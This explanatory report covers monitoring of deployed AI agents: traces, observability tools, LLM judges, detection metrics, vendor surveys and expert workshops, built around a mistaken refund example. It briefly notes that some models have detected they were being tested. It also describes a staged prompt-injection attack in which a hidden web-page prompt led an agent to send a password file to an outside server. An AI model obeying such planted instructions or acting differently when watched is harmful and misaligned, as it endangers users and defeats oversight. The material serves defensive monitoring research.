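# Monitoring Deployed AI Agents: Fragmented Tools, Missing Standards, and the Checking of Outputs for Hallucination and Bias

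## How a deployed agent is monitored

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as searching, calling other programs and writing to databases. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as having at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The notice also points out that organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight. A deployed agent is one in real use, for example answering a company's customers.

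Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system in use and comparing the results with an expected level. A shop might count its agent's refunds each hour and alert an engineer when the count doubles. Evaluation usually happens before release, when developers run the agent on prepared tasks and score the results. (Tool vendors also use "evaluation" for the scoring of live outputs, which is part of monitoring.) In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why testing before release is not enough. Test environments leave out much of what real users do, a model may respond differently to the same input at different times, and some models have detected that they were being tested.

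Observability is the degree to which people can work out what a system did and why from its telemetry, the data it sends out about itself while running. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies tools and formats for telemetry, emphasizes problems that nobody foresaw. In the shop, monitoring produces the alert about doubled refunds, but the engineer needs observability to open one of those refunds and find the reason.

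Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, two of which matter most here. Operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure, while functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended. An agent can do well on operational measures for months while doing badly on functionality.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that she received headphones 44 days ago, doesn't like them and wants her $129 back. The shop's policy allows refunds to the card within 30 days of delivery and only store credit from day 31 to day 60. The shop's agent makes one model call to plan, looks up the policy, makes a second model call to decide, and calls the payment service. In the second call, the model applies the 60-day limit to card refunds, missing that only store credit is allowed after day 30. The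 agent refunds $129 to the customer's card and replies, "Our policy allows refunds to your card within 60 days, so your money is on its way."

The agent's telemetry comes in three main kinds. A log is a timestamped message, such as "14:02:07 refund issued, order 5512, $129". A metric is a number that summarises many events over a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of calls that fail. A trace is the linked record of everything the system did to serve one request. It is made up of spans, each recording one timed step. Here is the trace of the refund, with invented figures. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

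| Span | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Tokens in / out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 0.00 | 4.60 | 1,950 / 165 | 200 OK |
| Model call: plan the work | 0.02 | 1.10 | 640 / 45 | 200 OK |
| Policy lookup | 1.14 | 0.18 | – | 200 OK |
| Model call: decide and write the reply | 1.35 | 2.40 | 1,310 / 120 | 200 OK |
| Payment call: $129 to card | 3.78 | 0.75 | – | 200 OK |

Real traces are longer. In the runs that *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) collected for research on fault detection, a typical execution had from tens to a few hundred spans, and a representative run of a database assistant had 64. Each span included an identifier, kind, status, start time and duration, and usually the step's input and output. Some spans recorded memory operations, safety filter decisions or handoffs between agents.

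A program emits telemetry only if someone adds or switches on instrumentation, the code that produces it. The telemetry fields also need names that different tools can read, and OpenTelemetry publishes a set of them called semantic conventions.

### Why a wrong answer can look healthy

In HTTP, the protocol web services use to communicate, the code 200 means that a request succeeded. Each 200 in the refund is accurate, because the lookup returned the policy, the model returned text, and the payment service paid the sum it was instructed to pay. The mistake is a mismatch between the policy and the decision, and no column of the table depends on the text of either.

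Standard monitoring practice developed around crashes, delays and overload. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, recommends four "golden signals" for any user-facing service: latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the system is). The refund took 4.6 seconds, added one request to the traffic, raised no error and used very little capacity. All four signals would have looked the same if the agent had correctly offered store credit.

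That guidance classes a 200 response with the wrong content as an "implicit" error and warns that only end-to-end tests of the system can detect it. OpenTelemetry's primer gives a similar example of a shop that is always up but does not always put black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. The gap is therefore older than agents, but agents widen it because end-to-end tests reveal much less about how they will behave. A tester can click on the shoes, check the basket, and expect ordinary code to do the same for the next customer. A tester can also script the 44-day refund, but a pass is weaker evidence about the next customer, who will word the request differently and whose answer comes from a fresh run of a model with some randomness in it.

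*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run agent systems, describes two failures of this sort. In the first, a patient asks a medical scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then finds no new slot, yet all its tool calls return success. In the second, an expenses agent classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace shows the normal path from receipt to payment. A simple rule about the order of the spans would catch the scheduling mistake. The expenses mistake is harder to catch because the spans are in the right order, so someone or something has to read the receipt.

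Tools made for language models record more than conventional ones do, including the prompt (the text sent to the model), the response, the token counts and the tool calls. According to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), neither a 200 from a conventional tool nor a count of 256 reply tokens from a language-model tool shows the operator whether the agent's behaviour is still reliable. This slightly understates the usefulness of the newer tools. If the refund trace includes the text of its inputs and outputs, a person who opens it can compare the policy with the reply and see the error within a minute. But someone has to open it, and nothing in the trace indicates that this refund should be checked rather than any of the thousands of others.

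In long runs, a failure can also appear many steps after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an out-of-date memory record at step 3 and fails because of it at step 18. Ordinary spans have no field for how fresh a memory record is, so if the shop's lookup had returned last year's policy, its row in the table would be identical.

### Where the data can be captured

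A team can collect telemetry in the application's code, at a gateway between the application and the model, or in the underlying operating system. Where it collects the telemetry determines which parts of a run are recorded.

OpenTelemetry's *Instrumentation* distinguishes code-based from zero-code methods of recording spans inside the application. With code-based instrumentation, developers write the lines that emit spans and choose their contents. Zero-code instrumentation attaches to a program without changing its source. OpenTelemetry notes that it typically covers the libraries the program uses, so requests, responses and database calls produce spans but the application's own logic does not. For the refund, a zero-code tool could produce most of the table above. It would not add a field such as "days since delivery: 44", because that number means something only in the shop's own logic.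 A developer can record it by hand, which allows a rule that stops late refunds to cards.

A trace captured inside the application covers only the components that report to it. An agent that can run commands may write and run a script or start another program, and *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that what the script or program does can be missing from that trace.

A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its calls to models. Hughberg and Cole's *Enhancing AI Gateway Observability* describes tracing in one such product, Envoy AI Gateway. The product is now called Agent Router, according to Apache SkyWalking's *Agent Router (formerly Envoy AI Gateway) Monitoring*. It produces a span for every request to a model without any change to the applications that use it. If an application has its own instrumentation, its spans and the gateway's join into one trace. By default, the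 gateway's spans contain the full request and response. Envoy AI Gateway's *GenAI Distributed Tracing* explains that this allows other software to score live outputs for correctness and hallucination. The monitoring data therefore also includes customers' messages, which the product has controls to redact.

In the refund example, the gateway would capture both model calls. The record of the deciding call would contain everything needed to find the error, since the policy text is in the input and the mistaken reply is in the output. The gateway would also record the model's instruction to pay, but if the agent contacts the payment service directly, the gateway would not record whether the payment went through.

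Recording an agent's activity at the operating-system level relies mostly on eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) to observe network traffic, files and processes. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to link what the model wrote to what the machine then did. It reads the model's traffic where the encryption library handles it as plain text, and records which processes start, which files they open and which connections they make. It then links the two streams by descent (the agent started the process), by time (the event falls within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response) and by content (a file name or command in the response appears in a later system call).

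The monitor slowed the coding agent Claude Code by only 2.9% on average, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%, across three programming tasks each run three times with and without it. Zheng and colleagues also staged an attack in which an agent built a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's password file to an outside server. The monitor reduced 521 events to 37 linked ones, and a second language model read those and rated the run as a likely attack. The test covered only this one staged attack and did not count how often the same setup would flag harmless work.

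OpenTelemetry has its own eBPF tool, stable since release 1.0.0, which records calls to the main model providers without code changes. It runs only on Linux, and OpenTelemetry says it cannot always recover details specific to an application. Capture at the operating-system level records activity that would otherwise be missed when a coding agent runs commands all day. It adds little for the refund agent, because misreading a policy leaves no trace in files or processes.

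### What counts as a wrong output

In this field, "hallucination" can mean either a false statement by a model or a statement that the material supplied to the model does not support, and papers often shift between the two senses. Wang and colleagues collect several more definitions from earlier work, including answers unrelated to the prompt and uncertain answers given with unwarranted confidence.

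The agent's claim that policy allows card refunds within 60 days is a hallucination in both senses, because it is false and the retrieved text doesn't support it. A claim can also be a hallucination in only one sense. If the lookup returned an old policy that did allow card refunds for 60 days, the source would support the agent's claim, but the claim would still be false. The agent might also add that refunds usually arrive within five working days, which is true of this shop but doesn't appear in the retrieved text. A checker that compares replies with sources would pass the false claim and flag the true one. Readers of an accuracy figure for a hallucination detector therefore need to know which sense its makers meant.

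An agent can also do the wrong thing while saying nothing false. If the reply had been only "Your $129 is on its way", it would have been true, because the payment had gone through, but the payment would still have broken the policy. Checks limited to the text of replies miss these errors, and for an agent with access to money or records, they may be the most serious ones.

Bias is a systematic difference in how outputs treat groups of people or viewpoints. The agent is biased if it grants late refunds more often to customers who write fluent English than to customers with equally late requests who do not, even if every reply reads well. Because bias can't be detected from a single trace, the shop would have to compare many similar requests across groups, and it would need to know which group each customer belongs to.

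A reviewer needs ground truth, the correct answer or label, to judge whether an output is wrong. For the refund, the ground truth is the decision a competent employee would reach under the current policy. It is rarely available when a live agent replies. Either an employee has to spend time working it out, or it emerges weeks later in an audit.

### How live outputs get a score

Without ground truth, organisations use four main methods to score live outputs. The methods differ in cost and in which errors they can detect.

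Rules are the cheapest way to monitor an agent. A few lines of code can check every request before any money is sent and block any card refund more than 30 days after delivery. This rule works only if the delivery date is available as data and someone anticipated the error. Rules are also good for checking a reply's form, such as whether it includes an order number.

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. They read a sample of traces or use the product as a customer would. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied a live agent system whose 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of its incidents. The best detector of silent failures was a person who looked at the output as a user. Its successor, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that people found roughly 70% of a set of 22 incidents this way. Both findings come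 from one system and cover only incidents that the tests had missed, so they do not measure how human reviewers compare with tests in general. The main limit on human review is volume, since staff can read only a small part of what a busy agent produces.

User feedback comes from ratings, complaints, reopened tickets and disputed charges. It is easy to collect and reflects what people received, but it overrepresents errors that hurt the person reporting them. The customer with the headphones got her $129 in cash and has no reason to complain, whereas a customer wrongly refused a refund very likely would. A shop that relied on complaints alone would conclude that its agent was too strict.

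An LLM judge is a language model that scores the output of another model or agent. For example, a judge might receive the customer's message, the policy and the agent's decision, then score whether the policy supports the decision and give a reason. Hughberg and Cole suggest running such judges on traces from live traffic. A judge can read for meaning at a volume no staff could manage, but because it is also a language model, it can make the same kinds of mistakes. The daily LLM observer in *When Errors Become Narratives* found a fabrication, but on another occasion it wrongly reported that a text was truncated.

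*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) proposes combining these methods in layers. The first layer checks the trace of every run for signals that take little compute to detect, such as repeated tool errors. The second automatically measures whether the evidence supports the answer, and an LLM judge reviews only the ambiguous cases. Support for this design is thin so far because it comes from one agent configuration and one benchmark, with 30 traces checked for correctness.

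The timing of a check also matters, because some actions cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues built 32 small tasks, including refunds and order changes, ran each three times, and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. With no intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct final state. When the agent learned of a failure at the end and tried again, 99% did, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because a later correction could not erase a change already made to the wrong order. With a monitor that followed each run and interrupted it at a suspected error, that share rose to 87.5%. The monitor caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs, but it is unlikely to do as well on live traffic, where errors are unplanned and subtler. For the refund agent, the check therefore belongs between the call that decides on the refund and the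 call that pays it.

Every such check also makes errors, which five measures describe. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 50 wrong. A check flags 60 of its decisions, and 40 of those are wrong.

- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are wrong: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the check flags by mistake: 20 of 950, or about 2%.
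- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low: here 0.73.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to checks that give a graded score, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

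## What organisations say in surveys

Three companies that sell monitoring tools published surveys in 2026 on how organisations monitor their software, including AI agents. Splunk, which is owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering across ten countries, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*. New Relic and the firm Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering leaders and practitioners worldwide. Young (2026) summarises the results for New Relic in *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*. ETR also worked on the smallest of the three surveys, Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), which covers 300 IT and engineering decision-makers in North America, Japan, Latin America and Western Europe.

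All three sponsors sell a remedy for the problems their surveys describe. Splunk (2026), for example, advertises a product that tracks hallucinations, bias, drift (change over time) and accuracy in agents' responses. Sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers lead the press release, though this doesn't make the answers false. Their influence probably matters less when respondents can look up the answer, such as how many tools their organisation runs, than when they are asked about their concerns. In Splunk's survey, 83% said they were "concerned about the unintended consequences of AI agents", a statement that is easy to agree with and doesn't commit them to doing anything.

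A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for who agreed to answer. If the respondents were a random draw, the margin of error for a figure near 58% would be about two percentage points in Splunk's survey and about six in Grafana's survey of 300. For its larger community survey, Grafana Labs (2026) gathered 1,363 responses from 76 countries through online outreach and industry events. The form for the next edition, Grafana Labs' *5th annual Observability Survey*, is open on the web and offers a chance to win company merchandise. People who respond to such a call probably care more about monitoring than their peers do, so the results may make monitoring practices look better than they are.

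### Confidence about hallucinations

When Splunk asked directly about hallucinations, 85% of respondents said visibility into them was important, and 58% thought they were good at achieving it. Reports differ on what the 58% affirmed. Gibson writes that they "claim they're effective" at seeing hallucinations. Palmer (2026) writes in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* that their organisations can effectively monitor for potential hallucinations. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that they can "reliably catch" an invented answer.

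Catching answers reliably is a much stronger claim than monitoring effectively. A dashboard is effective in one sense if it shows that the rate of unsupported replies has doubled, even if it misses many individual ones. Gibson and Palmer both write about effectiveness, so "reliably" is probably the journalist's word, not Splunk's. Respondents may also have understood "hallucination" in different ways.

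Whichever wording is right, the 58% is the share of people who hold an opinion, and that opinion can be wrong without anyone noticing. The check on refund decisions flags 60 of 1,000, and 40 of those are wrong. A manager who reads the flagged cases sees that two alerts in three are correct and may well call the check effective. The check found 80% of the wrong decisions if the agent made 50 in all, but only 44% if it made 90, and the manager sees the same 60 alerts in either case. Finding out how many errors the check missed requires reviewing a sample of the decisions it didn't flag. Splunk's survey collected opinions about detection and did not test any detectors, so evidence of their accuracy has to come from controlled tests.

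The difference between 85% and 58% also does not measure the share of organisations in trouble. Nearly everyone can agree that visibility is important, since agreeing commits them to nothing. The 42% who did not claim to be effective may include some whose systems contain no language model, or only a minor one.

### Agents that help and agents that need watching

The surveys use "agent" for software in two roles. Some agents are tools for the IT staff. If the shop's payment service goes down, such an agent might read the logs and suggest that a faulty update caused the outage. Others, like the refund agent, serve customers, and the IT staff have to monitor them. An organisation can have many diagnostic agents and still not know whether its refund agent answers correctly.

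Many of the more positive results concern diagnostic agents. According to Pogorelec, 62% of Splunk's respondents frequently rely on agents to work out why a system broke. Palmer reports that 86% found AI had made them faster at detecting IT or security problems, and 36% called the improvement significant. However, 14% had a worse experience. Palmer says problems became harder for them to detect and resolve, while Pogorelec says their recovery was slower. One cause was the time engineers spend double-checking an agent's reasoning, which Pogorelec calls the "verification tax".

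Grafana's questions about trust are also about AI as a helper. Among the decision-makers it surveyed, 85% were comfortable with AI that investigates without changing anything, but only 50% with AI that deploys changes to production. The most common barrier to adoption, which 26% named, was that the technology isn't reliable enough yet. These answers are useful to someone buying or selling a diagnostic agent, but they have little bearing on whether anyone would notice the $129 refund.

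One of Splunk's figures is harder to interpret because Pogorelec and Gibson describe it differently. Pogorelec writes that more than half of respondents have no way to measure whether diagnostic agents identify the right cause. Gibson gives the figure as 56% and describes it as the share unable to measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality". An AI workload is any AI system that an organisation runs, so Gibson's description also covers the refund agent. Gibson's version is probably the right one, because it names the metric and appears among other findings on monitoring AI.

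On that reading, however, the 56% fits awkwardly with the 58% who consider themselves effective at seeing hallucinations. The two shares add up to 114%. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 14% of respondents claimed to see hallucinations effectively while being unable to measure the quality of responses. This isn't strictly a contradiction. A team might spot individual hallucinations in a review without having any overall score, or might take "quality" to include tone and completeness. But it does suggest that some respondents meant something fairly loose by "effective". (On Pogorelec's reading the tension disappears, because the two figures would be about different agents.)

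### Agents that nobody monitors

New Relic's survey gives a more alarming figure. Young writes that "a full quarter of organizations" have put agents into production with no monitoring. This may not be a quarter of all organisations, because Young sets aside the 25% that "haven't deployed or don't plan to monitor" agentic AI and gives the figure while describing the remaining 75%.

Read literally, the quarter is a share of all the organisations in the survey, or about 640 of the 2,575 respondents, which is a third of the 75%. If Young meant a quarter of the 75%, the share of all organisations falls to about 19%, or some 480 respondents. The literal reading is the more natural one. The true share could be above a quarter, though, because the group that Young sets aside includes both organisations that have no agents and organisations that don't intend to monitor the ones they have, and the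 latter are also running agents unmonitored, or soon will be.

Another reason the figure may understate the problem of wrong outputs is that it counts only organisations with no monitoring at all. A shop that tracks only its refund agent's speed and failed calls would count as monitoring it, but would still miss the $129 error. The share of organisations that don't check what their agents tell customers must be at least as large as the share that check nothing, and is probably a good deal larger.

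Digitalisation World's *The role of observability in the evolution of agentic AI* reports another vendor's survey, in which 70% of organisations used observability for real-time insight into agents' behaviour and decisions. Use was highest while organisations were implementing agents, at 69%, and lower once the agents were in operation, at 57%. Dynatrace, which sells an observability platform, publishes the same figures by stage. The difference is a little surprising, since real customers use the agents only once they are in operation, but some respondents may not have reached that stage.

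The organisations in that survey most commonly validated agents through data quality checks, human review of outputs and anomaly detection. Of these, only human review would be likely to catch the refund error, because the agent read correct data and a $129 refund to a card is not an anomaly.

### Who is responsible

Splunk's figures on responsibility help explain why agents go unmonitored. Palmer reports that 38% of respondents had no clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI in their organisation. In answer to another question, 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it.

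Those are separate problems, even if some respondents have both. Without an owner, nobody has the job of checking the refund agent. If another team owns it, that team may be checking it well, but the respondent can't see the results or act on them. Mark Woods, a technical adviser at Splunk, describes only the first problem in a remark that both Palmer and Pogorelec quote: "When agent observability is everyone's job, it becomes nobody's job." Appointing an owner would solve that problem, but in the second case the respondent needs access to the other team's monitoring.

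The 42% also affects how to read the rest of the survey. Splunk asked people in IT operations and engineering. If a data science team in the same company scores the agent's answers, an operations engineer may not know and may report that the organisation can't measure response quality. Splunk's numbers could therefore understate how much monitoring organisations do, even if they accurately reflect what operations staff can see.

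Pogorelec gives an example of a dispute over ownership, in which an agent gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. The engineers see a performance failure, while the security team sees what looks like an attack meant to overwhelm the service. Cases like this seem to be bringing the two groups together. Gibson reports that 81% of respondents said monitoring AI had increased collaboration between observability and security teams. The share whose observability teams troubleshoot with security rose from 62% in 2025 to 77%, and the share whose teams exchange data rose from 74% to 84%.

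Such cooperation helps with runaway loops and break-ins, but it would do little about the mistaken refund. An engineer and a security analyst could read the trace together and find no failure and no attack. The people who know the refund policy, and would recognise the mistake, work in customer service or finance. None of the three large surveys was designed to question them. A survey of both customer service staff and the people who run the monitoring at the same company could show how many of the errors known to the first group reach the second.

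### More tools, or fewer?

Pogorelec reports that about half of the respondents to Splunk's survey have observability tools that were not designed to monitor AI. These organisations can wait for their supplier to add AI features or buy another tool.

New Relic's figures suggest that many organisations are buying observability tools. Young writes that the average organisation ran about four in 2025 and is heading back up to five in 2026, after two years of decline. The rise may be smaller than it sounds. New Relic's *Observability Forecast 2025 Report* (2025) put the average at 4.4, which Young evidently rounds down. If Young also rounded the 2026 figure, that average lies between 4.5 and 5.5, and the increase is between 0.1 and 1.1 tools. The sample also grew from 1,700 to 2,575, and a different mix of companies could shift the average by a few tenths even if no company bought anything. Even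 an average of five would be below the 2023 figure, which the 27% fall over the following two years implies was about six.

Young says the rise is "likely because" adopting AI brings in new, narrow tools made specifically for it. This conjecture is reasonable, given what Splunk's respondents think of their existing tools, but the announcement includes no count of AI-specific tools to support it.

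A forecast by the research firm Gartner gives a rough idea of how much new AI tools could raise New Relic's average number of tools per organisation. According to APMdigest, Gartner expects 40% of organisations that deploy AI to adopt dedicated AI observability tools by 2028, to monitor models' performance, bias and outputs. If each of those organisations added one tool, the average would rise by at most 0.4 by 2028. New AI tools alone could therefore explain a small rise, but they could explain a whole extra tool per organisation only if buyers were taking several each or adoption were running far ahead of the forecast. The forecast could easily be too low.

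Grafana's survey seems to show the opposite trend. When asked about their organisation's current observability approach, 53% of respondents said they had a unified platform across the whole organisation, and another 25% were moving to a unified strategy. Only 20% described their approach as siloed by team or function, and 2% had no defined strategy. Consolidation was rated very or extremely important by 79%. Only 36% called their own consolidation efforts very successful, but 86% called them at least somewhat successful.

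Grafana also reports that 96% of organisations with a completed unified platform considered their consolidation at least somewhat successful, compared with 66% of those still in silos. This is weaker evidence for consolidation than it looks, because a successful consolidation is mostly a finished one, and organisations that had finished were almost bound to report success. Evidence that they found more faults, or found them sooner, would be better.

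Other surveys have produced very different answers to a similar question. *The State of Observability 2026* (2026), from Middleware, another vendor, found that 7.4% of respondents relied on a single platform, while 46.7% ran two or three tools at once.

| Survey | Respondents | Arrangement described | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middleware | 407 engineering heads, platform architects and other technical leads | A single unified platform | 7.4% |
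| Grafana Labs | 300 IT and engineering decision-makers | A unified platform across the organisation | 53% |
| Splunk, in Gibson | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | A single observability platform | 67% |

A spread from 7% to 67% is too wide to be sampling error, so respondents must be using "single" and "unified" in different ways. Earlier data from New Relic (2025) supports this, since the median organisation in that survey ran four tools. If 53% of organisations really ran only one, the median would be one. Most of the companies that describe themselves to Grafana as unified therefore probably have one main platform with several other tools around it.

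If "unified" is used in that sense, the rise in tools New Relic found and the consolidation Grafana found can both be true. Suppose the shop moves all its logs, metrics and traces to one platform, and a month later buys a separate service in which an LLM judge scores the refund agent's replies. It would report a unified platform to Grafana and one more tool than before to New Relic. Grafana's results may reflect this pattern. The most common reason for higher spending on observability, at 61%, was new products added to the stack, and Grafana connects these products with AI features.

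The two surveys also reached different people. Grafana asked decision-makers, whereas 65% of New Relic's respondents in 2025 were practitioners. A practitioner would count a free tracing tool that they use every day, but the director who signed the contract for a unified platform may not know that one team installed that tool for its own agent.

Plans to consolidate tools are a poor guide to whether organisations will do so. In the 2025 survey, 52% of organisations intended to move to a unified platform within 12 to 24 months. A year later, the average number of tools had risen, and half of organisations still told New Relic they would prefer a single platform. Some of those plans may still be carried out, as the two years aren't over.

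The number of tools is only a rough measure of fragmentation. The shop's engineer may get a complete picture of the refund from five tools if they use the same field names and can join their spans into one trace. But if two tools share no identifiers, the engineer would have to match the payment to the model's decision by hand. The surveys' headline figures don't distinguish between these situations.

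### The cost of watching

Kamal Hathi, who runs Splunk, told Dubie (2026), in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*, that an agent in production emits four to five times more telemetry, though it is unclear from his remark what kind of program he was comparing it with. Splunk sells the storage and analysis of such data, but an increase is plausible because an agent's trace can hold a lot of text.

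In Splunk's survey, 57% of organisations reported spending more on monitoring their infrastructure than on the infrastructure itself. Descriptions of this finding also vary. Gibson writes of "telemetry costs", which suggests the collection and storage of data, while Dubie and Pogorelec write of observability as a whole, which could include tool licences and perhaps staff time. "Infrastructure" is also ambiguous. A company that rents its language model from a provider may own very little infrastructure behind its agent, which would make the comparison easy to believe. The finding would be extraordinary if it covered all of a company's servers and networks. Operations staff also may not see the accounts, so the figure is better evidence that people worry about these costs than of how large the costs are.

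Unpredictable costs seem to trouble respondents more than high ones. Pogorelec reports that half had received a surprise telemetry bill during the year, and that 60% said unexpected spikes caused more operational strain than a high but steady cost. More than half (55%) said they couldn't control their AI spending.

The decision-makers in Grafana's survey gave a calmer account, although spending rose in the past year for 78% of them and 73% expected another increase in the next. Nearly all (97%) saw at least some value in the extra spending, but that includes 36% who could not yet put a clear number on that value. People who approve a budget have some reason to find it worthwhile, so the 36% may be the more informative figure.

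How organisations control observability costs affects how well they can check their agents. Elastic, another vendor, found that 96% of organisations were taking steps to control these costs. For example, 51% were consolidating tools and 41% were moving less critical systems to cheaper ones. Some of these steps reduced monitoring, with 42% limiting observability to critical environments and 33% deploying fewer data collectors. A reviewer would need the full text of prompts and replies to find the refund mistake, but that text is bulky, which makes it tempting to cut.

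## What practitioners and experts report in interviews and workshops

Vendor surveys can estimate how many organisations fail to check their agents, but their fixed questions reveal little about why. Interviews and workshops reach far fewer people but let them explain the obstacles in their own words. Two studies with data from 2025 cover most of this topic. NIST asked experts what makes monitoring hard, and a group of university and industry researchers asked engineers how they check agents already in use.

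### NIST's three workshops

Rao and colleagues held their workshops online in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 from the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that works with the agency. NIST describes the participants as about 200 outside experts plus staff from more than ten agencies. (The attendance figures add up to 216, although the account of the method gives a total of over 250.)

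Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, along with excerpts from the 87 papers. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim. Rao and colleagues don't report how many people raised each obstacle, so their list is good evidence that an obstacle exists but can't show which obstacles are most common.

The reviewers' six categories of monitoring cover much more than wrong answers. The examples here apply them to the refund agent.

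| Category | What it measures | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refunds that follow the policy |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Response times and failed payment calls |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality | Whether customers understand why they got store credit |
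| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Messages with hidden instructions to pay |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Whether the agent refuses some groups more often |

Neither hallucination nor bias has its own category. A false claim about the policy would probably count under functionality, while the workshop question about disproportionately harmed groups appears under large-scale impacts. A company that divided the work by category could easily give the two problems to different teams.

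### Why the experts find monitoring hard

Many of the complaints were about missing guidance. Attendees said there were no standards to monitor against. They didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or what to do when a tool reported an anomaly. A shop that wants to monitor its refund agent therefore has to decide for itself what to measure and when to act, with no outside reference for judging whether those decisions are adequate.

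Guidance is hard to write partly because the right measure depends on what the agent is used for. The shop needs to know whether each payment follows its policy, while a hospital with a note-taking agent needs to know whether a summary leaves out an allergy. Code that checks the payments is useless for checking the summaries. One attendee said that such differences kept their organisation from building monitoring features that all its teams could share. A general standard could require every team to measure correctness, but each team would still have to define it, so standards may solve less of the problem than some attendees hoped.

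Attendees also raised the shortage of ground truth, which makes it hard to set a baseline. Without correct labels from the agent's first weeks, the shop has nothing to compare later results with. If reviewers find that 5% of this month's refund decisions break the policy, the shop can't tell whether the agent has become much worse since launch, has stayed the same, or makes fewer errors than the human staff. Attendees wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far results could deviate from them before triggering a review.

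Even a good baseline can mislead if the mix of requests changes. After Christmas the shop gets more late returns, which its agent handles worst, so its overall error rate would rise even if the agent had become no worse at any type of request. Attendees asked how to detect when a model has gone stale, and a rising error rate alone isn't enough to show that it has.

Logs scattered across distributed infrastructure make it harder to reconstruct what happened. The refund leaves records on the shop's servers, at the model provider and at the payment company, each with its own clock and identifiers. Because of delays between machines, no monitor can record the state of every component at the same instant. If the delivery date in the order database changed while the agent was deciding, the shop might never find out which date the agent read. Some activity leaves no record that the organisation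 can reach, for example when employees use AI services through personal accounts.

Privacy limits how much of this material a reviewer may see. The message explaining a late return might mention an illness or a death in the family. Even if the customer's name is deleted, timestamps and activity details can still identify them. A weekly summary of common requests would protect customers better, but a reviewer couldn't find the mistaken $129 refund in it.

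Cost and staffing affect the quality of monitoring as well as its quantity. Attendees said it was expensive to keep people involved and to follow long agent tasks. One warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with blind spots and overconfidence. Attendees also named two problems in choosing a measure, the streetlight effect (looking where data is easiest to find) and Goodhart's law (a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it). The shop could run into both by judging its agent on complaints, which are easy to count and would drop if the agent granted every refund.

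Weak incentives make these problems worse. Attendees said that suppliers have no reason to build monitoring until customers want it, and that AI companies reward speed. A company that reports an incident helps others avoid it but may damage its own reputation. Internal procedures can also discourage careful work. One attendee described waiting months for permission to run a field study. The workshops did not settle who should monitor a system and who should repair it, which is consistent with the confusion over ownership in Splunk's survey.

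### How teams check agents in production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied what teams do despite these obstacles. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilot use. The agents handled tasks such as processing insurance claims, diagnosing outages and answering calls in several languages. An online survey drew another 306 valid responses, 86 of them about deployed systems. Many respondents skipped optional questions, so some of the best-known results are based on answers from about 30 people.

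| Finding in Pan and colleagues | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of human checking | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| Model-based checking, including LLM judges | 52% | 31 survey respondents |
| Rule-based checking | 42% | 31 survey respondents |
| At most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| Response times of minutes or longer are acceptable | 66% | 53 survey respondents |
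| "Core technical performance" ranked first | 38% | 29 survey respondents |
| No formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

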